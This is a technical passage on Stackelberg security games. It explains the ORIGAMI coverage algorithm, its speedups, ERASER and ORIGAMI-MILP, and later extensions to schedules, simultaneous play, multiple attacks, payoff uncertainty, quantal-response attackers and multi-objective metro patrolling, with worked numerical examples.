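The first test in the loop checks whether a target would need more than full coverage, and the second checks whether there are too few guards. After the loop, the program lowers *k* as far as the remaining guards allow. It then raises *k* if the attacker's payoff would otherwise fall below a covered payoff, which coverage cannot achieve. The last line sets the final coverage, leaving every target outside the attack set at zero. The program does not use the defender's payoffs.

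### One guard and four targets

Suppose a defender with one guard faces this game:

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | −5 | −9 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −8 | −3 | 3 |

The targets are already in the right order. With no guard, the attacker gets 10 at target 1. A full-time guard there would lower this payoff by 20, so lowering it by 2, to 8, where target 2 joins, takes 2/20 = 0.1 of a guard.

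The next jump is from 8 to 5, where target 3 joins. This jump takes another 3/20 = 0.15 of a guard at target 1 and 3/10 = 0.3 at target 2. The defender has now used 0.55 and has 0.45 left.

Lowering *k* from 5 to 2, where target 4 would join the attack set, would require another 0.15 of coverage at target 1 and 0.3 each at targets 2 and 3. That total of 0.75 is more than the 0.45 the defender has left, so the loop ends with three targets in the attack set. Their ratios are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.25, so the remaining 0.45 lowers *k* by 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8, to 3.2. Target 1 gets 0.09 of this coverage, and targets 2 and 3 get 0.18 each.

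| Attacker's payoff level *k* | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 (too expensive) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.30 |

The attacker now expects 3.2 at each of the first three targets and 2 at the fourth. The defender expects −4.9 from an attack on target 1, −1.2 from one on target 2 and −7.02 from one on target 3. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the attacker strikes target 2 because it is the best of the three for the defender.

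Other ways of using the guard do worse:

| Plan | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Target attacked | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard always at target 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | −6 |
| Equal coverage | 0.25 each | 2 | −3.5 |
| Coverage in proportion to the attacker's uncovered payoff | 0.40, 0.32, 0.20, 0.08 | 2 | −2.8 |
| ORIGAMI | 0.34, 0.48, 0.18, 0 | 2 | −1.2 |

The attacker strikes target 2 under all four plans, so the defender's payoff depends only on how much coverage target 2 has. But moving 0.02 of coverage from target 3 to target 2 raises the attacker's payoff at target 3 to 3.4. The attacker then strikes target 3 instead, and the defender's payoff falls to −7.24.

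The tie-breaking rule matters here because the defender would lose almost six times as much if the attacker chose target 3 instead of target 2. Reducing coverage of target 2 by 0.01 removes the tie and lowers the defender's payoff only to −1.3.

With a second guard, the defender has enough coverage to lower *k* to 2, and the loop ends because there are no more targets to add. The remaining 0.7 of a guard lowers *k* to 0, which gives coverage of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker still strikes target 2, but the defender now expects a payoff of 2.

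### When a target reaches full coverage

In the example, the attacker's covered payoffs are all negative, so no target comes close to needing a full-time guard. Suppose instead that the defender has two guards and that a failed attack on target 2 is still worth 6 to the attacker, perhaps for the publicity.

As before, the first jump puts 0.1 of a guard at target 1 and lowers *k* to 8. The next jump would lower *k* to 5, but the attacker can get 6 at target 2 even with full coverage there. The loop therefore ends with 1.9 guards left and only targets 1 and 2 in the attack set. Distributing all 1.9 would lower *k* to 4.55, but that would require an impossible coverage of 1.73 at target 2. So *k* stops at 6, where target 2 has full coverage and target 1 has 0.2. The attacker strikes target 2, the defender gets 4, and 0.8 of a guard stays unused.

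Lowering *k* to 6 in the same game takes 1.2 guards. With one guard instead of two, coverage therefore runs out earlier, at *k* = 6.36, with 0.18 at target 1 and 0.82 at target 2.

Kiekintveld and colleagues' printed pseudocode has the wrong inequality signs in its stopping test, so a program that followed it literally would exit the loop on the first pass. Their prose explanation gives both stopping rules correctly. Even with the signs corrected, the printed pseudocode fails in the one-guard game above. It records a limit of 6 as soon as it finds that target 2 would need more than full coverage. It then sets the coverage for that limit without checking that there are enough guards, and so assigns 1.2 guards when the defender has only one. To avoid this, the final *k* has to be the higher of the level at which the guards run out and the highest covered payoff in the attack set. The pseudocode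 earlier in this section uses this rule.

### From *T*² steps to *T* log *T*

Each pass of the loop recalculates the coverage of every target in the attack set. If the set grows to include all *T* targets, the passes update 1 target, then 2, then 3 and so on, for a total of about *T*²/2 updates. Lerma and colleagues therefore describe ORIGAMI's running time as growing with the square of the number of targets. This is far less work than listing patrols, but most of the updates are unnecessary.

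To decide whether a jump is affordable, the program needs only the total coverage, and two running sums are enough to calculate it. Let R be the sum of the ratios in the attack set, and let S be the sum of each ratio multiplied by the target's uncovered payoff to the attacker. Adding up the coverage formula over the set gives

```
total coverage needed for level k  =  S − k · R
```

Each new target adds one term to R and one to S. With targets 1 and 2 in the set, R is 0.15 and S is 1.3, so reaching level 5 takes 1.3 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.55 of a guard. Target 3 raises R to 0.25 and S to 1.8, and reaching level 2 would take 1.8 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.3 guards. Setting the total equal to 1 gives *k* = (1.8 − 1) / 0.25 = 3.2. By keeping these running sums, the program calculates the individual coverages only once, at the end. Sorting becomes the slowest part, taking on the order of *T* log *T* steps.

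A footnote in the 2009 paper suggests a different shortcut, a binary search for the size of the attack set. Shi and colleagues developed this into ORIGAMI-BS because their own algorithm has to solve many ordinary security games. The method guesses a size *s*, assumes that the first *s* targets on the sorted list are tied, and calculates *k* and the coverages. If any coverage is negative, the set is too large. If *k* is below the uncovered payoff of the next target, the set is too small, because the attacker would prefer that target.

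In the four-target game with one guard, the search first tries two targets and finds *k* = 2, but the unguarded target 3 is worth 5 to the attacker, so the set is too small. It then tries three targets and finds *k* = 3.2, which passes both tests. If it had tried all four, *k* would have been 2.86, and target 4, which is worth only 2, would have needed a coverage of about −0.09. Each guess halves the range of possible sizes, so a million targets need about 20 guesses. The total is again on the order of *T* log *T* steps.

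Lerma and colleagues also found a *T* log *T* method for the general problem and a faster one for a special case. In the special case, a failed attack on any target is worth nothing to the attacker, and either there is only one guard or no target ends up fully covered. The faster method finds the median uncovered payoff without sorting the targets, tests whether the attack set should extend below that point, and so settles half of the targets at once. It then repeats this with the undecided half. The work is proportional to *T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2*T*, so the running time grows linearly with the number of targets.

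For a million targets, *T*² is 10¹² and *T* log *T* is about 2 × 10⁷, which is 50,000 times smaller. Both versions always give the same answer, so the only reason to use the slower one is that it is slightly easier to program.

### ORIGAMI-MILP

Kiekintveld and colleagues also wrote this idea as a mixed-integer linear program, ORIGAMI-MILP, which a general-purpose solver can handle. It resembles ERASER, with the same coverage probabilities cₜ and large constant Z, but its yes-or-no variables gₜ mark every target in the attack set instead of only the one the attacker strikes.

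```
minimize k, subject to

attack set:        gₜ is 0 or 1 for every t
resource limit:    0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 for every t, and the cₜ add up to at most m
best payoff:       A(t) ≤ k                     for every t
ties:              k − A(t) ≤ (1 − gₜ) · Z      for every t
no waste:          cₜ ≤ gₜ                      for every t
```

The program minimizes the attacker's payoff, *k*, and does not include the defender's. This works because covering each target only as much as needed to hold the attacker to the lowest possible *k* is also optimal for the defender.

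The "best payoff" constraint makes *k* at least as high as the attacker's payoff at every target. Where gₜ is 1, the "ties" constraint also makes *k* no higher than that payoff, so the two are equal. The "no waste" constraint allows coverage only where gₜ is 1. A target can therefore have coverage only if the attacker's payoff there is exactly *k*. This rules out guarding a target that the attacker would ignore anyway, and guarding one so heavily that the attacker's payoff there falls below *k*.

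Without the yes-or-no variables, the program would still find the lowest *k*, but it could put any leftover guards anywhere. In the two-guard game where target 2 has full coverage, it could place the spare 0.8 of a guard on target 1, which would take target 1 out of the attack set. This does no harm there, because the attacker would strike target 2 anyway, but in the earlier example from Korzhyk and colleagues, misplaced spare coverage left the defender much worse off. Solving the ordinary linear program for *k* and then applying the coverage formula would also prevent such misplacement, without any yes-or-no variables.

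ORIGAMI-MILP has as many binary variables as ERASER, but they are much easier to handle. When a solver lets ERASER's binary variables take fractional values, the resulting bound on the defender's payoff is too loose to be useful. The same relaxation of ORIGAMI-MILP immediately gives the best value of *k*, because the binary variables affect only where spare coverage may go. The solver still has to find whole-number values consistent with that *k*.

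### From 20 targets to a million

All the methods in the 2009 paper compute optimal defences, so its experiments compare only time and memory. Kiekintveld and colleagues ran them on a computer with two 3.2 GHz Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory, and used CPLEX 9.0 to solve the MILPs. For most of the games, they drew each target's payoffs at random as whole numbers, between 0 and 100 for the defender's covered payoff and the attacker's uncovered payoff, and between −100 and 0 for the other two. Unless they said otherwise, each result is an average over 20 games.

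The first comparison had five guards and up to 20 targets. At 20 targets, DOBSS, the algorithm used at Los Angeles airport, took 4.68 minutes on average, while ERASER took 0.002 seconds, making it about 140,000 times faster. There are 15,504 ways to place five guards on 20 targets, and DOBSS must store payoffs for each placement against each possible attack. It ran short of memory before its running times became very long. A newer computer would not have helped much, because going from 20 to 40 targets makes the table of payoffs about 85 times as large.

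The larger comparisons had to exclude DOBSS. On a game with 25 guards, 3,000 targets and more than 10⁶⁰ possible assignments, ERASER took 13.3 minutes, while ORIGAMI and ORIGAMI-MILP each took seconds. Since ERASER and ORIGAMI-MILP ran on the same solver, most of this gain must come from minimizing the attacker's payoff instead of comparing the defender's payoffs target by target. ORIGAMI's hand-written loop made it visibly faster than ORIGAMI-MILP only in larger games, in tests with up to 1,000 guards and 40,000 targets.

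To test how far ORIGAMI could scale, the researchers then ran it once on a game with 10,000 guards and a million targets. It finished in 1.51 hours.

A single run doesn't show how much the running time varies from game to game. This matters less for ORIGAMI than for a MILP solver, whose running time can differ greatly between games of the same size. The work ORIGAMI does depends mainly on how many targets end up in the attack set, which is fairly predictable when a million payoffs come from the same distribution. With one guard for every hundred targets and payoffs drawn as above, the attack set should contain about a sixth of the targets, or roughly 170,000.

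Real payoffs could easily produce a larger attack set. If a million flights were all about equally attractive to the attacker, nearly all of them would enter the set, and the published loop would make about 35 times as many updates. The test game's payoffs were whole numbers, so its million targets shared only 101 possible uncovered payoffs, with about 10,000 targets tied at each value. A program that added tied targets to the set at the same time would have needed fewer than 20 jumps.

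The random games also hardly tested the rule for full coverage. The attacker's payoff was at most 0 at a covered target and at least 0 at an uncovered one, so no target could need a full-time guard until *k* had fallen to 0. Lowering *k* that far takes about one guard for every two targets, but the largest games had between one and three guards per hundred targets. For the same reason, they could not have exposed the missing check in the printed pseudocode.

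The running times of the slower algorithms also depend on the number of guards. *Thwarting adversaries with unpredictability* (Jain, 2013) relates running time to the "deployment-to-saturation ratio", which is the number of guards available divided by the number beyond which more guards stop helping. For DOBSS and several other solvers, random games were hardest to solve when this ratio was near one half. In the 2009 tests, games with five guards and 20 targets had a ratio close to one half, but games with 25 guards and 3,000 targets had a ratio below 2%. ERASER may therefore take longer than 13.3 minutes on a game of that size with many more guards.

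With random payoffs, a target's value to the attacker is also unrelated to its value to the defender, which is probably not true of real payoffs. This difference doesn't affect ORIGAMI's running time, because ORIGAMI never uses the defender's payoffs. ERASER does use them, so its running times on random games are a less reliable guide to its running times on real ones.

### The airport and the air marshals

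The paper also includes three games based on real security problems. One is the airport's game, with six dogs and eight terminals. The other two each cover a week of flights and combine public flight schedules with invented payoffs and numbers of marshals. For the flights, Kiekintveld and colleagues used an extension of ERASER called ERASER-C. In ERASER-C, a guard follows a schedule that covers more than one target, such as an outbound and a return flight, and some guards can work only some of the schedules.

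| Game | Assignments listed by DOBSS | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport dogs | 784 | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | out of memory after 435.6 seconds | 1.57 seconds |

Each running time is an average over 20 runs of the same game, so it does not measure performance for other weeks or other payoffs. At the airport, the new method saved less than a second on a problem that DOBSS could already solve. The time saved grew with the number of assignments, and for the large air marshal game the new method was the only one to finish.

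A test on random games with schedules gave a similar result. The games had eight guards of three kinds, each able to work about a third of the schedules, and every schedule covered two targets. With 20 targets, DOBSS ran out of memory in all but three of the games, while ERASER-C remained fast.

The tests with schedules did not include ORIGAMI, because it cannot solve such games. It raises each target's coverage separately, by exactly the amount needed to keep the tie, but a marshal who flies out on one plane and back on another adds coverage to both flights at once. Kiekintveld and colleagues give a small example with one guard, three targets and two schedules, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. If the defender wants coverage of 0.5 at targets 1 and 3, the guard has to use each schedule half the time, so target 2 is guarded all the time even if less coverage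 would be enough.

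## From 2010: which changes to the game preserve the property and which destroy it

ORIGAMI works because the lowest-*k* plan is the best defence, and because adding up the coverage is enough to tell whether the guards can carry it out. From 2010 on, researchers dropped the assumptions of the 2009 game one at a time. Some changes leave the best defence unchanged and only make it hard to compute, while others make a different defence optimal.

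### Guards who follow schedules

In the earlier example with schedules {1, 2} and {2, 3}, target 2 has a marshal all the time only because the marshal must cover every target on a schedule. A marshal who may skip target 2 can guard target 1 alone on half of the days and target 3 alone on the other half, which is the coverage the defender wanted.

Korzhyk and colleagues call this condition "subsets of schedules are schedules". When it holds, guards who can deliver one set of coverage probabilities can also deliver any lower set by skipping stops at random. The defender can therefore start from any plan that holds the attacker to the lowest possible *k* and reduce each target's coverage to the amount in the formula. The earlier proof that no other plan does better still works, because it doesn't depend on how the guards deliver the coverage.

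Without the condition, the lowest *k* can be a bad choice. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with two targets that also appeared in the example about leftover guards:

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

This time there is one guard, who must cover either both of these targets or two others that are worth at most 1 to the attacker. Guarding targets 1 and 2 every day gives the lowest possible *k* of 3, but the attacker then strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2. If the guard covers them on only half of the days, both are worth 3.5 to the attacker. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the attacker then strikes target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. The defender therefore does best by guarding them half the time, since with any more coverage the attacker would strike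 target 2.

The condition holds for airport police, who can leave out a terminal, but not for air marshals, who have to fly home. In principle a marshal could fly back as an ordinary passenger, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

Compulsory stops preserve the property if the guards are identical, no two schedules share a target and a failed attack is worth nothing to the attacker. A guard then reduces the value of every target on a schedule by the same proportion, so the most attractive target stays the most attractive and the defender can treat the whole schedule as a single target. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on realistic test games for game-solving algorithms, uses a similar construction in a proof, sorting the schedules by their most attractive target and calculating how far down the list the guards can push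 the attacker.

### Coverage that no patrol can deliver

ERASER-C, the 2009 program for games with schedules, keeps ERASER's constraints on payoffs and replaces the simple limit on total coverage. Its new variables are qₛ, how often any guard uses schedule s, and hₛ,ᵣ, how often guards of type r use it:

```
target coverage:    cₜ = the sum of qₛ over all schedules s that include t
schedule use:       qₛ = the sum of hₛ,ᵣ over all guard types r
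guards available:   for each type r, the hₛ,ᵣ add up to at most
                    the number of guards of that type
```

Each type of resource can use only the schedules open to it, and no target's coverage cₜ may exceed 1. Kiekintveld and colleagues warned that the resulting coverage may be impossible to achieve if the schedules form an odd cycle, such as three schedules that each cover a different pair of the same three targets. Flights avoid this problem because each schedule pairs an outbound flight with a return flight.

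*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) shows that ERASER-C can fail even without an odd cycle if the guards differ. Suppose there are two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, C and D. One marshal can fly A and C or B and D, and another can fly A and D or B and C. If each marshal uses both options half the time, ERASER-C adds up the halves and counts all four flights as fully covered. But whichever options the marshals take, they share one flight and leave another unguarded. They therefore guard only three of the four flights at once, and average coverage cannot exceed 75%.

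Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr then worked out when a computer can find the optimal defence in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. They assumed throughout that guards may skip stops.

| | One target per schedule | Two targets, one from each of two groups | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical guards | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
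| Guards with different schedules | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The second column describes outbound and return flights, so scheduling marshals based in different cities is NP-hard.

If each guard protects one target, the defender can solve a linear program for each target the attacker might strike, with a variable for how often each guard goes to each target. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann turns these frequencies into a lottery over actual assignments. If identical guards each protect a pair of targets, and the set of allowed pairs is arbitrary, there may again be no lottery that produces the frequencies. For example, suppose six targets form two triangles and each guard can protect any two targets in the same triangle. Three guards appear to give full coverage, but they can protect only five targets at once. For this case the paper uses the program with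 one variable for each complete assignment, adding assignments only as they become useful. Finding the next useful one is a matching problem that computers can solve quickly.

The proof for schedules of three targets uses a game with a third as many guards as targets, in which the attacker succeeds at any unguarded target. The defender can be certain of stopping the attack only if some choice of schedules covers every target exactly once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is exact cover by three-element sets, a well-known NP-hard problem.

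The hardness results hold even when the players' interests are exactly opposed. In such games the defender wants the lowest *k*, so the only difficulty is determining what coverage the guards can deliver. These are worst-case results, though. In tests on realistic flight data, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that simple heuristics produced assignments very close to the coverage ERASER-C computed.

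### Ties that the defender cannot break

Schedules also undermine the assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The usual justification is that the defender can break a tie by moving a little coverage, but schedules can make this impossible. Guo and colleagues give an example with one guard, four targets and four schedules. The standard solution uses three of the schedules a third of the time each, and gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker chooses target 2. But no small change makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice. Using the first schedule less makes target 1 more attractive, and any other change makes target 3 or 4 more attractive. With small changes to this plan, the defender can get at most −2/3, by steering the attacker to target 1.

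Their remedy, the *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*, has the defender count only on inducible targets, those that at least one defender strategy makes the attacker's only best choice. Mixing a tiny amount of that strategy into the one the defender wants to play breaks any tie in favour of the target, even if the two strategies are very different. Targets that always have the same value to the attacker, whatever the defender does, must be treated as a group, and the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the defender. In the example, the best such plan uses the first and fourth schedules half the time each. Targets 1, 3 and 4 then tie, and using the first schedule slightly less steers the attacker to target 1, for a payoff close to −1/2.

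The standard plan and this remedy coincide, under a mild assumption, when guards may skip stops. In other games, the standard plan can do arbitrarily worse. Guo and colleagues show how to find the remedy by solving ordinary security games, with only a polynomial amount of extra work.

The choice between optimal plans also matters when coverage is left over, as in the earlier example of an attacker whose preferred flight is cancelled. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding more robust plans in games with schedules. The method repeatedly calls a subroutine that solves a scheduling problem, and in the paper's experiments the average number of calls grew with about the square of the number of targets.

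### An attacker who cannot watch

So far the attacker has known the coverage probabilities. Some attackers cannot learn them, for example when the officers work undercover, so the two players effectively choose at the same time. The standard prediction for such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that this change makes no difference to ORIGAMI's coverage. Their proof compares the game with a zero-sum twin, in which the attacker's payoffs are the same and the defender's are their exact opposites. Suppose the attacker strikes target t with probability a(t). In the real game, extra coverage there is worth a(t) times Dᶜ(t) − Dᵘ(t) to the defender. In the twin, it is worth the attack probability times Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t). The proof therefore gives the attacker in the twin different probabilities:

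```
a′(t) = a(t) · (Dᶜ(t) − Dᵘ(t)) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)),
        rescaled so that they add up to 1
```

With these probabilities, the defender ranks all coverage plans the same way in the twin as in the real game. The attacker's best replies are the same too, since the attacker's payoffs haven't changed. Every Nash equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same coverage. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, known as *minimax* strategies, so the same is true in the real game. If guards may skip stops, every optimal strategy for a defender who commits first is also a minimax strategy. At a deeper level, this is why ORIGAMI can ignore the defender's payoffs, because it solves the zero-sum twin, where they don't appear.

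In the stadium example, coverage is still 0.6 for the stadium and 0.4 for the station, but the defender's expected loss changes. A guard saves the defender 5 at the stadium and 10 at the station, so in the simultaneous game the attacker has to strike the stadium twice as often as the station to keep the defender from shifting coverage. The defender's expected loss is 2 when the attacker strikes the stadium and 6 when the attacker strikes the station, which averages to 3.33. A defender who commits first has an expected loss of only 2, because the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour.

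Many games have several Nash equilibria, and a player who prepares for the wrong one can do badly. In security games with a single attack, any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker, so this risk does not arise.

When guards may not skip stops, the committed strategy can differ from every Nash strategy. In the two-schedule example above, the committed strategy covers targets 1 and 2 half the time, while the only Nash strategy always covers them. Such games seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack and compulsory schedules of two or three targets, the committed strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as they added more schedules. For the remaining games, *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain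 Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) builds the defender's doubt about whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy into the game.

*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites the equivalence as the reason for modelling sensor scheduling as a zero-sum game. The zero-sum model is sound for choosing coverage if the sensors meet the condition on schedules, but it does not predict how often a real attacker would strike each target or what the defender would lose.

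### Several attacks at once

If the attacker can strike more than one target, the defender's own payoffs matter again. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard protects three targets from two simultaneous attacks:

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −10 | −9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

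Target 1 is worth at least 5 to the attacker even with a guard, so one attack always falls there. With a single attack, the guard should stay at target 1. With two attacks, that plan leaves target 2 open to the second, and the defender gets −10 in total. The defender does better by covering targets 1 and 2 half the time each. Target 2 is then worth 3 to the attacker, the same as the unguarded target 3, and under the usual tie-breaking rule the second attack goes to target 3. The defender loses 1 at each of the two targets, for a total of −2.

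The guard hardly reduces the damage at target 2, so coverage there is useful only because it drives the attack elsewhere. With a single attack, redirecting it this way never beats the lowest-*k* plan. It can help here because the attacks hit targets in order of attractiveness, and the defender can redirect the second attack without deterring the first.

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) proves that finding the best strategy for the defender to commit to is NP-hard. The defender must choose which targets to steer attacks away from, and this choice resembles the knapsack problem. Each target needs a certain amount of coverage before the attacker gives up on it, deterring an attack there saves the defender a certain loss, and total coverage is limited. Even a game with one guard can encode any knapsack problem.

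The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium, which can be seen as a more complicated relative of ORIGAMI. It starts with no guards and gradually adds coverage, adjusting the attack probabilities so that the strategies stay in equilibrium. The number of phases and the work in each phase both grow in proportion to the number of targets, so the running time grows with the square of that number.

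ORIGAMI's coverage remains a Nash strategy when the attack probabilities from the single-attack equilibrium, multiplied by the number of attacks, are all at most 1. This condition is plausible when there are many similar targets, but it fails in the stadium example, where two attacks would require striking the stadium with probability 4/3.

All these results assume that the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each attack. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, drop this assumption for networks, where losing two connected parts may do more damage than the two separate losses added together.

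*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of attacks change from round to round. The defender doesn't know the number in advance, so the method uses past rounds to choose the next defence. It relies on a MILP with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of target, attacker type and possible number of attacks. The defender's total shortfall against the best fixed defence in hindsight grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the average shortfall per round. This guarantees how fast the defender learns, but the MILP can still be slow to solve.

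### Payoffs known only within a range

ORIGAMI needs exact attacker payoffs, but a security agency can only estimate them roughly. If the agency describes its uncertainty as a list of possible attacker types with probabilities, the problem becomes NP-hard. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) avoids this by giving each attacker payoff only a lowest and a highest possible value. The defender then maximizes the worst outcome over all payoffs in these ranges.

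For a given coverage vector, let R be the highest payoff that the attacker can be sure of, found by using the lowest value in every range. A target is a possible choice for the attacker if its highest possible value is at least R. These targets form the *potential attack set*, which takes the place of the attack set. The algorithm guesses a payoff D\* for the defender and tests whether the guards can guarantee it:

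1. Choose one target to be the source of R. Give it just enough coverage for an attack there to be worth D\* to the defender, and calculate R.
2. For every other target, find the coverage that would make an attack there acceptable to the defender, and the coverage that would rule an attack out. Use the smaller amount, adding more if it's needed to keep the target's lowest possible value from exceeding R.
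3. Add up the coverage. If there are enough guards, D\* is achievable. Otherwise, try another target in step 1.

The two amounts in step 2 are

```
acceptable:   (D* − Dᵘ(t)) / (Dᶜ(t) − Dᵘ(t))
ruled out:    (Aᵘ(t) − R) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)),   using the highest possible Aᵘ and Aᶜ
```

or zero if the result is negative. The second is ORIGAMI's coverage formula with R in place of *k*. Each test takes on the order of *T*² steps, and a binary search finds the best D\* to within a chosen error after a few dozen tests at most. This is slower than the best versions of ORIGAMI but still polynomial.

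Suppose that in the stadium example the unguarded waterworks may be worth anything from 2 to 5 to the attacker, while the other payoffs are exact. The best guarantee then comes from moving a little coverage to the waterworks:

| Plan | Stadium | Station | Waterworks | Loss if the waterworks is worth 3 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| Range method | 0.558 | 0.358 | 0.083 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

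The second plan needs a tiny further adjustment to make the stadium strictly the most attractive target. The defender gives up about 0.2 to remove the risk of losing 50. Unlike ORIGAMI, the range method uses the defender's payoffs, because the attacker no longer breaks ties in the defender's favour and some attacks are much worse for the defender than others.

### An attacker who makes mistakes

Real attackers may also misjudge which target is best, or not care about small differences. A common way to model this is *quantal response*, in which the attacker usually chooses better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability of an attack on target t is

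```
q(t) = exp(λ · A(t)) / the sum of exp(λ · A(s)) over all targets s
```

The number λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0, the attacker picks a target at random. As λ grows, the attacks concentrate on the targets with the highest expected payoff.

Against such an attacker, coverage outside the attack set is no longer wasted, because every target has some chance of an attack. An additional tied target can also hurt the defender, because the attacker splits the attacks equally among tied targets instead of choosing the one the defender prefers. With λ = 1, the stadium example gives these results:

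| Coverage of stadium, station and waterworks | Attacker's expected payoffs | Attack probabilities | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 (ORIGAMI) | 4, 4, 3 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 11.1 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 7, 4, 1.5 | 95%, 5%, 0.4% | 3.7 |

The second plan raises the attacker's best payoff from 4 to 7 and leaves no tie between targets. It works because it draws nearly all the attacks to the stadium, where they do the least damage, and protects the waterworks against the few that remain. Against an attacker who never makes mistakes, the defender would lose 3.5 with this plan, compared with 2 with ORIGAMI's, so the defender needs a reasonable estimate of λ.

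ORIGAMI's plan does badly here mainly because of the waterworks. But even a very precise attacker would split attacks between the stadium and the station, causing an average loss close to 4. Shifting a little coverage from the stadium to the station would fix that part of the problem.

With quantal response, the defender's expected payoff is a ratio of sums of exponentials, and one level *k* no longer determines the best coverage. Finding that coverage requires other optimization methods, some of which An, Brown and colleagues describe in a 2013 patent application, *Optimal Strategies in Security Games*. The range method is a more cautious alternative and includes as a special case BRASS, an earlier model that James Pita and colleagues designed to be robust against human attackers.

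### Payoffs that the defender can change

A defender can sometimes change what an attack is worth, for example by raising the fine for poaching in part of a wildlife reserve or by making a computer look more valuable than it is. Once the payoffs are fixed, the game is ordinary and the maximal indifference property holds, so the difficulty lies in choosing the payoffs. Shi and colleagues show that at least one optimal plan neither guards nor alters any target outside the attack set. That plan makes the attacked target more attractive and the other targets in the set less attractive.

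How hard it is to choose the payoffs depends on the defender's budget. In the easiest case, each payoff can move freely within its own range. For each target in turn, the algorithm treats it as the one attacked, sets its payoffs to the top of their ranges and all the others to the bottom, and solves the resulting game with ORIGAMI-BS, the version that uses binary search. This takes on the order of *T*² log *T* steps in total.

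A second kind of budget lets the defender change the attacker's penalty by any amount, but only at a limited number of targets. A severe enough penalty in effect removes a target from the game. The algorithm considers the possible attack sets in ORIGAMI's order, taking the first *s* targets on the sorted list each time, and works out which of them to remove. This takes on the order of *T*³ steps. Removing targets one at a time, always choosing the change that helps most, is faster, but in one example with three targets it gives the defender 0.476 when 10 is possible.

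The hardest case is a budget for the total amount of change, which the defender can divide among the targets in any way. Shi and colleagues found a polynomial-time method only for a special case with a small budget and equal costs, and it gives an approximate answer. For the general problem they use MILPs and a branch-and-bound search, which discards a possible target of attack once another is shown to be better for the defender. The search handled games with up to 250 targets in a few minutes.

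## 2012: several attacker types and a frontier instead of one answer

The methods so far give the defender a single payoff to maximize. This works with one kind of attacker, and with several kinds if the defender can add up the harm they do. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices the city's metro, cannot easily do that, because there is no obvious way to measure lost fares, assaults and deaths on the same scale. Fare evaders cost the metro over $5 million a year. Criminals committed 1,216 thefts, robberies, assaults and other major crimes there in 2010. A terrorist attack is unlikely but could kill many people, as the train bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 did.

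*An extended study on multi-objective security games* (Brown, An and colleagues, 2012) uses the metro as its main example. The metro has 70 stations and over 300,000 passengers on a weekday. Many entrances have no turnstiles, so the department relies on random patrols and ticket inspections. The three kinds of offender probably prefer different stations. Fare evaders may like busy ones, where an inspector is less likely to pick them out, while criminals may like quiet ones with fewer police. Terrorists may choose stations of economic or cultural importance. Checking tickets may also reduce crime, but the department has too few officers to guard every station against all three.

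### Weighting the attacker types

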